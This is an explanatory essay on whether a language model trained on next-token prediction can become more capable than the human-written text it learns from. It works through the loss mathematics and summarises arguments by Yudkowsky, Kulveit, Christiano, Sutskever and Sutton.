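# Whether a next-token predictor can be more capable than the text it predicts

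## What a next-token predictor is trained to do

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each piece of text that could come next. The large models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set those weights by training. Throughout the first part of training, the network receives the beginning of a text and has to predict what comes next, repeating this exercise over trillions of words that mostly came from people.

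This exercise is called next-token prediction. People have long disagreed about whether a network that learns only to predict human writing can become more capable than the humans who wrote it. Part of the answer depends on the training objective, which can be stated exactly in mathematical terms.

### Tokens and the probability of a text

Networks work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. A typical vocabulary holds between 30,000 and 100,000 tokens, according to *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026). Most English words are a single token, but words in other languages break into more. The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) counts 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title by Einstein.

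A text is then a sequence of tokens $w_1, w_2, \dots, w_T$, and its probability is a product of conditional probabilities, one for each token given everything before it:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

This is ordinary probability theory and holds for any text. Predicting one token at a time is therefore no narrower a task than predicting whole documents. A model that assigns the right probabilities at every step also assigns the right probability to every complete sentence, legal brief or record of a chess game.

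### The loss

Jurafsky and Martin explain the training with a guessing game that the mathematician Claude Shannon described in 1951. One player picks a passage and the other guesses it letter by letter from left to right, learning the correct answer after each mistake. In Shannon's example, the player guessed every letter of THE correctly, then missed the first three letters of ROOM before guessing the M.

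Training a network follows the same pattern, except that the network puts out a full list of probabilities in place of one guess. The cross-entropy loss measures how well it did. At each position the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and the training program averages this over the text:

$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

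where $q$ stands for the model's probabilities. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. In a toy example that Jurafsky and Martin use, the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary has only four tokens: "all" gets probability 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the text goes on with "all", the loss at that position is 1.18 bits. If it goes on with "that", the loss is 3.64 bits. The program then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller, and repeats this for billions or trillions of tokens.

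During training, the network always predicts from the real text. Even when the network gives most of its probability to a wrong token, the program feeds in the real one for the next prediction. Engineers call this teacher forcing.

The training score depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It doesn't measure truth or good sense, so where a writer misspelled a name or got a sum wrong, the error counts as the correct answer.

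### The lowest possible loss

Let $p$ stand for the generating process, meaning whatever produced the training text: the writers, and also the events that they report. The expected loss is the average of $-\log q$ over the text that this process puts out. Adding and subtracting $\log p$ splits it in two, as *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) does in a three-line proof:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[-\log q]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_p[-\log p]}_{H(p)}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\log\frac{p}{q}\right]}_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

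The term $H(p)$ is the entropy of the source, the unpredictability that remains even for a reader who knows the source's probabilities perfectly. Changing the model does not affect it. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the source's. It is never negative and is zero only when the two agree. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) derives the same split token by token, with the average entropy of the next token given the preceding text as the lowest possible loss.

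Suppose a source emits token A 70% of the time and token B 30% of the time, with each draw independent of the last. Its entropy is $-0.7\log_2 0.7-0.3\log_2 0.3=0.88$ bits. A model that gives A 90% and B 10% has an expected loss of $-0.7\log_2 0.9-0.3\log_2 0.1=1.10$ bits. The difference of 0.22 bits is the divergence.

| Model's probabilities for A / B | Expected loss (bits) | Excess over the entropy |
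|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 50 / 50 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 90 / 10 | 1.10 | 0.22 |
| 99 / 1 | 2.00 | 1.12 |

The 90/10 model does worse than one that gives each token a 50% probability, even though it correctly ranks A as more likely. If the models were scored only on correct guesses, the 70/30, 90/10 and 99/1 models would tie, since all of them would guess A every time and be right in 70% of cases. The cross-entropy loss separates them because it depends on all the probabilities they assign, and it penalizes overconfidence heavily.

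The loss has a unique minimum, which is the source's own distribution over next words for every context that the source can produce. This is an old result, which Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) state as a proposition in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*. A prompt that the source would never produce contributes nothing to the loss, so the proposition does not determine what a model does with it. Saunshi and colleagues also point out that no real model reaches the minimum, because data are finite, the search for good weights is imperfect and the network can express only some functions. For instance, the network's last step usually works with fewer dimensions than there are words in the vocabulary, so even the best network is guaranteed to match the source only in part.

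Web text comes from millions of people, so a model has to work out from the context what sort of text it is dealing with. Kong and colleagues build this into a simplified statistical model in which each document has a hidden context, such as "friends in a bar", that makes "beer" or "wine" more likely after "ordered a". The predictor is not given the hidden context but can estimate it from the words so far, and part of their bound on the error shrinks as the document gets longer. A fact that shapes the text without appearing in it is called a latent variable, and the writer's skill can be one too. An ideal predictor continuing a weak student's essay would therefore give high probability to the mistakes such a student would make next.

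People read the split of the loss in two ways. The loss is lowest when the model copies the source, which suggests that the model's ability is capped at the source's level. But the divergence stays above zero until the model has learned every regularity in the source, however hard to find, and the derivation doesn't refer to the writers' skill.

### From probabilities to text

The network computes its probabilities in a forward pass. Software first splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with an embedding, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers. The embeddings then pass through a fixed stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer combines information from the current position with information from earlier ones and then transforms the result. After the last layer, the network gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, and the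 softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Every prediction uses the same number of layers, so predicting a comma takes as many steps of computation as predicting the last digit of a long multiplication.

The network outputs only probabilities for the next token, so separate software has to pick a token, append it to the context and run the network again, repeating this until a special token marks the end. Always picking the most probable token gives generic and repetitive prose. Plain sampling, which draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, can produce strange sentences, because each odd token is unlikely but there are so many of them that one is drawn fairly often.

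The common compromise is a setting called temperature, which changes only the choice of token, not the model's weights. The software divides every raw score by the temperature before it applies softmax. In Jurafsky and Martin's example with "So long and thanks for", the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 at temperature 1 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. At temperature 10, the four tokens have nearly equal probabilities.

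Sampling temperature can affect the quality of the output. A perfect model of the 70/30 source, sampled at temperature 0.5, emits A about 84% of the time. If A is the right answer to some question and B is a common error, the model is right more often than the source, which is one way a model can outperform the experts it learned from. If the more common answer is the error, lowering the temperature makes the output worse.

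### Base models and the systems people use

A network that has had only this training is a base model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introduction for researchers, explains that base models complete text and do not follow instructions. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is a plausible continuation, because lists of exercises look like that, but it is useless as an answer.

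Developers therefore continue training the model, which is called post-training. Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages. Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. It keeps the cross-entropy loss but counts only the tokens of the response. The loss is still lowest when the model's predictions match the probabilities of the source, which is now the people or programs that wrote the responses. Preference alignment then uses pairs of responses in which a human or another model has marked one as better. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems, for instance in mathematics, and a program checks the answers.

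In the last two stages, the model gets feedback on a whole response, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* emphasises. It is no longer trained to match the distribution of an existing body of text. A correct proof is rewarded whether or not a person would have been likely to write it, so the result that the best possible model is a copy of its source does not apply.

Almost everyone who uses a language model in 2026 uses a post-trained one. When such a model outperforms people, its performance alone doesn't show how much of the ability came from prediction and how much from post-training. To separate the two, researchers need models whose developers publish the intermediate stages. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents one such family, with three stages of base training, then separate lines of post-training for reasoning and for conversation, and another line that applies reinforcement learning directly to the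 base model. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses published checkpoints from this family and others to compare networks before and after each step.

### Three meanings of "more capable than the text"

Sometimes the claim is about the training objective, and means that a model can still lower its loss by improving after it has passed the writers' level. Shannon's game shows how this could happen. The person who wrote the sentence about the room already had the word in mind, but the player had to guess it. A model that writes as well as the author can still get better at guessing what the author will write. Whether getting better at this requires anything that should be called ability is a separate question.

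A different claim is that the network computes more than the writers did when they wrote. The objective alone cannot establish this, because training pushes the weights towards lower loss without specifying how the network should reach it. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that people who call these systems "just" next-token predictors confuse the process that shaped the network with what the network does. He notes that evolution selected humans for reproduction, but a human doing a sum is still doing a sum. As an example from inside a model, he cites work by a team at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The team found that the network represents quantities such as the position in the line as helical curves in a six-dimensional space, and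 compares these quantities by rotating the curves. Presumably no writer ever did this. The finding shows that the network's computation can differ from the writers', but not that it is larger, and it covers only line breaks.

People usually care most about whether a model can produce text that is better than any in its training data. A model at the exact minimum of the loss, given contexts from its training text and sampled at temperature 1, produces good and bad work in the same proportions as the source. Better output requires a departure from those conditions, such as a lower temperature, an unusual prompt, model errors that happen to improve the text, or post-training.

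Evidence on one of these claims often has little bearing on the others. An objective that sets no ceiling on capability matters little in practice if training stalls at a low level of capability. A network might also compute a great deal and still produce a mediocre essay, because the context makes a mediocre essay likely.

A base model trained only on text has no senses and cannot act and observe the result. Whatever it contains about roses or Charles Darwin came from sequences of tokens. Jurafsky and Martin expect that grounding, which connects words to the things they are about, would make models more powerful, but they call text alone "remarkably useful". A well-known thought experiment about an octopus that learns language by listening in on a cable points to a more pessimistic conclusion.

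Some hold that a next-token predictor can become more capable than the writers of its text, because lowering the loss further requires modelling whatever produced the text, which can be harder than writing it. Others hold that a predictor is limited to what its text contains, since it can learn only from patterns among words. Still others distinguish the predictor's abilities from those of the writers it imitates, so that a very capable network may write as a much less capable person would.

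## The view that prediction has no ceiling at the writers' level

In his April 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against the view that language models can't become smarter than people because they learn to imitate an internet that people wrote. A commenter called BabyBeluga had heard this argument from skilled engineers at Google, who thought that even a huge network must stop at human level. They dropped the argument when BabyBeluga showed them one of Yudkowsky's examples.

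### Texts that are easier to write than to predict

Yudkowsky imagines a list somewhere on the internet in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves, such as 8633, 89, 97. The writer picked two primes and multiplied them, but a predictor processes the line from left to right, so it can predict 89 with certainty only if it can factor 8633. A predictor that assigns equal probability to all 21 two-digit primes has a loss of $\log_2 21 \approx 4.4$ bits on the first prime, while one that can factor and has learned that the smaller prime comes first has a loss of zero.

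With primes of 300 digits, a laptop can still do the writer's job in a fraction of a second. The loss from guessing rises to about 987 bits, and nobody knows a practical way for ordinary computers to factor products of that size. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a GPT to factor them either. He uses the list to show that no law limits the intelligence useful for predicting a text to the intelligence that went into writing it.

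Hashes are a similar case. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters. The hash is quick to compute, but for a good hash function the only known way to recover the text is to try one candidate after another. If a page gives the hash before the text, the predictor has to work out the text from the hash, although the writer only had to compute the hash from the text. If the text came first, the predictor could compute the hash as the writer did.

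Yudkowsky contrasts prediction with training a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network produces fakes and another tries to tell them from real examples. The faking network could invent a text, hash it and write the hash in front. A predictor can't do this, because somebody else chose the text. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the contrast depends on letting the faking network make up everything, and that if it has to complete a given text so that the result looks human, its task is even harder than prediction.

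The other examples involve more ordinary kinds of text. Scientists writing the results section of a paper copy the numbers from an experiment they ran, but a predictor has only the preceding pages to predict them from. A journalist reports a day's events after they happen, though perhaps no human could have predicted them.

A predictor has to work out beforehand which mistakes a person will make, while the person makes them without trying. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to play them, mistakes included. Playing them accurately doesn't make her as error-prone as they are.

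People also spend hours or days on much of what they put online, while GPT-4 has to predict each token in what Yudkowsky calls "200 serial steps or however many layers it's got". To get the lowest loss on a rap battle that took someone an hour to write, the model would have to anticipate each line on the fly.

Yudkowsky's last example is someone who, when asked for random words, says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". Saying this takes no skill. He imagines a mind that has read the speaker's entire social media history and, on hearing the first three words, gives "mongo" a 20% chance. He says GPTs were not at this level. Such a mind could play the speaker very well while being smarter than the speaker, and he guesses that most of its work would go into figuring out exactly who the speaker is. He adds that people who predict how a flint handaxe will chip don't do it by behaving like a handaxe.

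### Text written by the whole universe

Cleo Nardo made a related argument earlier, in *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, after hearing someone assume that language models could never know more than people do. "GPT-N" stands for a future model in OpenAI's series.

Nardo thinks the process behind internet text includes the entire universe that its writers interact with, because they write about what they come across. Nardo grants that the assumption of a ceiling is attractive. If a model could predict the internet by modelling only the people who wrote it, it would have no use for knowledge that people lack, such as the genome of the next pandemic virus or proofs that no mathematician can find, because that knowledge isn't in the text.

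Nardo gives the example of chess. Stockfish is a program that far outplays any human, and the internet may well contain many games that it played against itself. A person typed those games in, but Stockfish chose the moves. A model that could play at Stockfish's level would predict those moves with a lower loss than one that could only play like a grandmaster.

Nardo gives two definitions of having learned chess in this sense. Either some circuit in the network's weights works as a chess engine, or someone could write a short, fast engine that tells the model two Stockfish programs are playing and makes whatever move the model predicts. A GPT's architecture may not be capable of meeting either definition, so Nardo claims only that human authorship of the internet doesn't rule it out.

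Stockfish is itself superhuman, though, so a model that matched it would surpass the people who typed in the games but not the process that chose the moves. The prime and hash examples are stronger, because predicting the text requires an ability that nothing involved in writing it needed. A commenter under *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* argued that experts specialise, so a model that matched every expert in that expert's own field would be far more capable than any one person.

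Superhuman chess is harder to reach without the engine games. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, a user called titotal imagined an advanced GPT trained on every chess game played by humans and none played by computers. It would need a brilliant understanding of chess to predict Magnus Carlsen's moves, but it would still be learning human chess, and Stockfish would easily beat it.

Tom Shlomi replied that this holds only if the text presents events in the order they happened. Texts often give the outcome first. If the winner is listed before the moves in the training games, he argued, a prompt such as "This is a game which white wins" could produce superhuman play. Similarly, a good enough predictor of texts that list the outputs of logic circuits before their inputs could solve any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. Shlomi didn't expect a real GPT to do this, but he attributed the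 limitation to training methods and architectures, not to the loss.

Bayes' rule shows how much the header can do for a perfect predictor of human games:

$$P(\text{move}\mid\text{White wins})=P(\text{move})\times\frac{P(\text{White wins}\mid\text{move})}{P(\text{White wins})}$$

If human players with White win half their games from some position, naming White as the winner can at most double the predicted probability of any White move. A brilliant move that they find once in a thousand games would come up at most twice in a thousand. The increase can be large only in positions that human players rarely win. So naming the winner improves the predicted play, but Shlomi's superhuman player needs more than this, and titotal was right that the games still bias the predictions towards human moves. The other evidence titotal gave, that GPTs couldn't yet avoid illegal moves, was about the models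 of April 2023.

Yudkowsky credits the most compact version of the idea to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever says that learning to predict text is learning to predict the causal processes of which the text is a shadow. His murder-mystery example, in which the next word is the culprit's name, illustrates the same idea. The shadow metaphor also suggests a limit, because different objects can cast the same shadow. Similarly, the loss can't distinguish between two accounts of the world that give every text the same probability.

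### What the examples prove

A ceiling at the writers' level would require the divergence term in the loss to reach zero once the model was as able as the writers. The list of primes is a counterexample. Someone who could write such lists all day would still incur hundreds of bits of loss per line when predicting another person's list, and all of that loss is divergence because the product determines both primes. Training therefore keeps rewarding better inference after a model reaches human level, which is enough to refute the Google engineers.

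Some of Yudkowsky's examples support this view better than others. The text before a prime or a hashed message determines what comes next, so a predictor can fail only through lack of ability. But a news report can include facts that no reader, however clever, could predict from anything written beforehand, such as the winning numbers in a lottery draw. This unpredictability is part of the entropy, which training cannot reduce. The "Mongo" example depends on whether a person's social media history bears on which nonsense word they choose. If it doesn't, an enormous mind has no more information to use than anyone with an ear for made-up words.

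How often a skill is useful also matters, because an ability that helps with one token in a billion barely changes the average loss. Another commenter on Yudkowsky, Ward A, gave the example of a sentence beginning "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". People care whether the model knows the country, but "rainy" and "capital" count just as much toward the loss. Ward A concluded that tests built around human interests greatly underestimate GPTs, because a model that rivals people on those tests has done so as a side effect. The same fact can also make one less hopeful about the primes, since a network with a limited number of weights may lower its loss more by using them to predict common words.

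### Kulveit's reply

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, wrote a long critical comment the day after the essay appeared. He agreed that predicting the internet has no ceiling at human level, and even that the task's difficulty is unbounded in the limit. He objected to the essay's ending, where Yudkowsky called it "naked mathematical truth" that GPTs train on a harder task than being an actual human, and then inferred that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do.

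Kulveit replied that being human is also an open-ended prediction task. A brain works partly by reducing its errors in predicting sensory input. A friend of his had analysed Large Hadron Collider data for the paper that reported the Higgs particle, work for which a human brain needs a predictive model of huge numbers of particle collisions as recorded by a complicated array of detectors and computers. With unlimited resources, predicting one's senses would amount to understanding everything that can be understood in the observable universe. The tasks of humans and GPTs are therefore equally hard in the abstract, but humans and GPTs differ in the data they try to predict, how they are built and what resources they have.

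Scott Alexander draws the same comparison on Astral Codex Ten to support his distinction between how a system was trained and what it does. Neuroscientists who hold the theory of predictive coding think the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensation and adjusting its connections to predict better. Kulveit thinks the comparison counts against Yudkowsky, because an objective with unlimited room for improvement has evidently not given people unlimited abilities.

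Kulveit's other objection is that perfect prediction tells us very little about what a real system will learn, because a real system has limited resources. He observed that some people try to predict lottery numbers, and that we learn hardly anything about them by imagining a mind that could succeed. Unless computation were absurdly abundant, a capable predictor given a list of random words would not put much effort into modelling the person who made them up. He thought a mind able to give "mongo" a 20% probability would be far beyond superintelligence, and too incomprehensible to be much help in thinking about GPTs.

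The same economy applies to mistakes. Kulveit divides them roughly into random ones, which nobody can predict without godlike powers, and systematic ones, which are often easiest to predict by reproducing the process that caused them. Suppose a pupil always forgets to carry and writes 47 + 38 = 75. Once the predictor has picked up the habit from the pupil's earlier sums, it can get 75 by adding the columns without carrying, and it doesn't need the right answer, 85. Yudkowsky's actress has to spot the habit, which the pupil doesn't, but after that she does the same work as the pupil. Economy can therefore push a predictor towards human ways of thinking, whereas Yudkowsky expected it to push away from them.

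Christiano agreed with more of the essay than Kulveit did. He too expected GPTs to think in ways very unlike humans, and to become much smarter than humans in the limit. But he thought it meant little to call the task hard when no GPT came close to the best possible score. He gave the example of a variant of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a cipher that is safe only as long as nobody can factor large numbers. Perfect play requires breaking the cipher, which makes the game harder, in a sense, than proving Fermat's last theorem, but a program can win a third of its games without doing anything hard. He also guessed that reaching GPT-4's loss on GPT-4's task was probably much easier than reaching human performance on the human task.

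Christiano's other comment concerned whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a human would say, or *via* predicting it, which the loss can't settle. One could ask a model how a news story will turn out, or ask it to predict a person reasoning step by step about the same question. If the second prompt gives better forecasts, part of the model's ability comes from repeating useful steps it picked up from people. Christiano thought each prompt did better in some ways. Models have a great deal of tacit knowledge about news stories that humans lack, but he expected the human steps to be more useful for most economically important work. In the limit the copied steps would hardly matter, but he thought AI would transform the world well before that limit, so he saw the question as one for experiments.

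### From the task to the trained network

In the LessWrong thread under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky answered Kulveit by narrowing his claim. He said he meant that being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task, and that he was responding to people who think training on human text can't give an AI abilities that humans don't have. He agreed that predicting text perfectly is not harder in principle than perfectly doing the tasks humans evolved for, and said he wasn't claiming otherwise.

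Kulveit still thought the comparison made little sense without a fixed standard of performance on each side. Predicting the signals in one's own retina well enough to live as a typical human is clearly easier than predicting the internet almost perfectly, but that isn't very informative. If the standard for predicting the internet is GPT-4's actual performance, the two tasks are hard to rank, because humans and GPT-4 would each fail at the other's task.

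The argument resumed when LessWrong users reviewed the best posts of 2023. One reviewer accused *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* of being a motte-and-bailey, in which a writer makes a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. The reviewer said the title and last line are about what GPTs *are*, while the body shows only that their *training task* is prediction. The reviewer found the same problem in the remark about the difficulty of being human, and preferred Nardo's post because it made only the modest claims.

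Defenders thought the critics had misread the essay. One wrote that it is about whether a model roughly as able as a human can still lower its loss by improving, which doesn't depend on how low the loss can ultimately go. Another said that the claim holds for practically every task, including chess and computing digits of pi, but that many people still get it wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that this was the reading he had intended.

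On that reading he is right, and Kulveit never disputed it. But the charge does apply to the essay's last two paragraphs. A task can reward superhuman inference without producing it, and even a superhuman network might have reached that level through many human-like steps. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, which appeared a month later, cites both essays for the modest point that skill at predicting text isn't bounded by the cognitive power of whatever produced the text. That point is consistent with the claim in the paper's title but doesn't establish it.

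Other readers doubted that the modest claim mattered in practice. A sceptic in the thread under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* saw no reason to think that networks and training sets of realistic size could ever produce such good predictions. The web surely has pages that explain RSA keys with worked examples, and a perfect predictor would have to factor the numbers in them. The sceptic said that Yudkowsky listed many such cases and assumed that models could come close to solving them, when he needed to show that this was plausible. The reply was that a model can be dangerous long before it can reverse a hash, and that nobody knew whether current methods would get that far. Both sides accept the point about the objective, and the sceptic's question has to be answered by measurement.

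A commenter in the same thread repeated an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that a model trained only on real text goes wrong when it has to continue its own. Sooner or later it makes a mistake that no human source would make, such as saying in a chess commentary that a queen is gone when it is still on the board. It then continues as though this were true and drifts further from its training data. Others answered that people also make mistakes and go back to fix them, and that most prompts are already unlike the training data. They proposed playing several games in a row to test whether the later ones got worse. If LeCun's argument is correct, it limits what a predictor can write at length, but the loss would still reward superhuman prediction of the next token.

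### Later versions

The argument has stayed in circulation, mostly with more accessible examples. New LessWrong posts were still linking to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* in 2026, among them *Implications Of Predicting The Next Token* on 19 May. *Aren’t AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book about superintelligence, replaces the primes with a physics professor. A student asks a question, the professor thinks in silence, and the transcript gives the answer. A model that could predict a novel answer the first time it appears would have to reason about physics at least as well as the professor. This conditional is true, but it doesn't show that the model would surpass the professor.

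*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026), credited to the same two writers and published in the newsletter AGI Friday, gives an example that goes further. Doctors write up patients with a new disease they don't understand, including a bat farmer who comes in with a cough and later develops a fever. To predict the fever from the earlier lines, a model needs something like a theory of the disease. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fever follows a cough in 30% of all patients but in 90% of bat farmers. A model that uses only the overall rate has an expected loss of 1.61 bits on whether a bat farmer will develop a fever, while one that has learned the connection has a loss of 0.47. A doctor who saw only one patient could not have known either percentage. Unlike in the primes example, a network could plausibly learn the pattern here, because evidence for it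 builds up over many records. But an epidemiologist with all the records might find it too, so the example shows a model surpassing each writer, but not necessarily people in general. The newsletter concludes only that there is "no clear ceiling", and adds that the missing pieces may or may not be there yet.

In the LessWrong exchange *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, dxu asked habryka whether a model trained on human text would reach human-level intelligence internally before its output began to match human output. habryka strongly predicted "many vastly superhuman capabilities", such as memorising more facts than anyone alive, predicting text better and writing code faster. A model could do all three and still reason worse than a good scientist.

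The reviewer who made the motte-and-bailey charge thought that by 2024 newer kinds of training had made the limits of a pure text predictor irrelevant in practice. *If Anyone Builds It* likewise describes only early models, such as GPT-2 and the first GPT-3, as pure predictors.

Sutskever has since expressed strong doubts about how well models learn. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he still described the training text as the whole world "as projected by people onto text". But he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this the most fundamental problem. He said a fifteen-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, yet knows it more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes that models make. A model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told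 about the second.

Sutskever compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and has a better career. He was thinking partly of reinforcement learning, where developers choose the exercises and may be tempted to pick ones that resemble the tests. Patel suggested that base training might provide the same 10,000 hours of practice without extra effort. Sutskever didn't reject the idea, but said it was very hard to tell how a model relies on its training data. A model might make a mistake, he said, simply because the data happened to give too little support at that point.

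These were one researcher's impressions of the models of late 2025, and he offered no measurements. They are consistent with the image of the shadow, which is about what perfect prediction would require. But they suggest that a network can become good at prediction by training on an enormous amount of text, without learning the underlying processes as deeply as a person would. Sutskever didn't believe that increasing scale a hundredfold would transform everything, and he expected further progress to depend on new research into how models learn.

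## The view that a predictor is held to what its text contains

Sutskever's doubts are about how well networks learn from text, whereas Richard Sutton doubts that text is the right thing to learn from. Sutton received the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards that follow. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 conversation with Patel, he argued that large language models mimic people rather than figure out what to do.

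Sutton argues that a system that copies people has no way of finding out where they were wrong. Some linguists argue separately that text is missing information, because words get much of their meaning from situations that the text leaves out. Both arguments lead to the view that a predictor can't be more capable than its text, but they set different limits.

### Copying without consequences

Suppose writers in the training text often answer a particular question, giving a popular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. The best possible predictor reproduces those proportions, with an expected loss of 0.97 bits. A model that swapped them would be right more often than the writers, but its loss would be 1.09 bits, so training would push it back towards the wrong answer. Averaging the writers doesn't help in general, since a plain average of experts provably can't outscore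 the best of them.

Patel suggested to Sutton that a network must build a model of the world to emulate trillions of tokens of internet text. Sutton disagreed, saying that people have a model of the world but that mimicking them is not the same as having one. He thinks language models can predict what a person would say, but not what will happen.

This contrast is too sharp because, as Nardo argued, the world people write about also shapes the text. If the training text includes a weather station's log, the next token may be a temperature that somebody read off a thermometer. To predict it well, a model has to predict the weather as far as the earlier entries allow.

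Sutton has a better point about influence. When Patel proposed next-token prediction as the model's goal, Sutton replied, "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." During training, the network never acts and observes the result, but gets a record of other people's actions and their results.

In a hypothetical example, half the patients with a disease have a severe form and half have a mild one. A drug lowers the death rate in both groups, but doctors give it to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. Their notes record the treatment and outcome but not the severity.

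| | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 60% | 80% |
| Mild cases | 5% | 10% |
| All patients, treated as the doctors chose | 54.5% | 17% |
| All patients, if a coin toss decided treatment | 32.5% | 45% |

A perfect predictor of these notes gives a 54.5% probability of death after "received the drug" and 17% after "no drug given". Both figures are correct as predictions of the notes, but anyone who took them as advice would withhold a drug that saves lives. A learner that could assign the drug by coin toss and watch the outcomes would discover that it works. More notes of the same kind wouldn't help the predictor, which would need notes that mention severity or a published report of someone else's trial. So a predictor can learn about causes from text only if some writer did the experiment or recorded the detail needed to infer them.

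### Whether prediction can be a starting point

Patel's main objection was that developers don't have to stop at imitation. Training on human text gives a model reasonable ways to approach problems, so it gets some answers right, and developers can then reward those answers. He pointed out that models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, and that such a model seems to have the goal of getting problems right.

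Sutton rejected the idea that imitation supplies useful prior knowledge. He said that prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth, and that language models have no truth to guess at because nothing defines the right thing to say. In reinforcement learning, the right thing to do is whatever brings reward.

This argument is persuasive about a base model alone, but not about the combination Patel described. Cross-entropy does have a ground truth, the token that came next. It lacks a standard for good actions, but a later stage of training can add one. That stage depends on the first, because a model that never produced a right answer would never receive a reward to learn from.

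Sutton conceded that starting from human knowledge never has to be bad, but he expected it to fail for historical reasons. In his influential 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he had argued that methods built on human knowledge eventually lose to general methods that can use more computing power. He considers language models a mixed case, since they use massive computation but also a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, and he speculated that researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it. This is a forecast about research and doesn't follow from the mathematics of prediction.

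They also disagreed about how people learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on seal hunting in the Arctic. The hunt has so many steps that nobody could reason them all out, so young hunters copy their elders and perhaps make small adjustments. Sutton accepted this account but called such imitation a small thing on top of the trial-and-error learning that humans share with squirrels. The example partly supports both of them, because hunters learn more by copying than one person could discover, but the skill they copy grew through people trying adjustments and seeing whether they worked.

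Sutton also complained that a trained model doesn't change when a user replies in a way it didn't predict. Patel answered that a model working on a mathematics problem will often notice that its approach is wrong and start again. But Sutton wanted learning that persists, because the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance, including what one particular client prefers. Within a conversation, a model can use what it has just read, but its weights normally stay the same. The prediction objective doesn't require this, since a developer could keep training the model on new text.

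### Learning from the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), Silver and Sutton turn these objections into a research programme. They accept that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but think it probably can't produce superhuman intelligence across many important subjects. They also say the supply of human data good enough to improve a strong system will soon run out.

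Silver and Sutton extend the argument to training on human ratings. When an expert judges a system's advice before anyone has followed it, the reward depends on the expert's opinion, so the system can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. They want "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened afterwards. A human report can be grounded, as when someone eats a cake and says whether it was tasty, but a cook's rating of the recipe alone is not.

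Silver and Sutton illustrate the danger of training without rewards from the environment by imagining systems trained on the human thought of earlier periods. A system trained 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, one trained 1,000 years ago in terms of God, and one trained 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Silver and Sutton write that without this contact with the world, a system becomes an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge.

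The example works best for facts that require new observations. A very good predictor of everything written by 1725 might have found patterns in astronomical tables that no astronomer had noticed, but it could not have found the later results that counted against Newton, because nobody had built the instruments needed to obtain them. A network's weights depend only on its training text and its developers' choices, so they can't contain measurements that nobody made, however much the network computes.

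Mathematics differs from empirical science because a new theorem follows from axioms that have long been in print, so only the proof has to be found. Sutton made much the same distinction to Patel, describing mathematics as closer to planning and saying that the empirical world "has to be learned". Silver and Sutton nevertheless list new theorems alongside new technologies and scientific breakthroughs as things that existing human data cannot capture.

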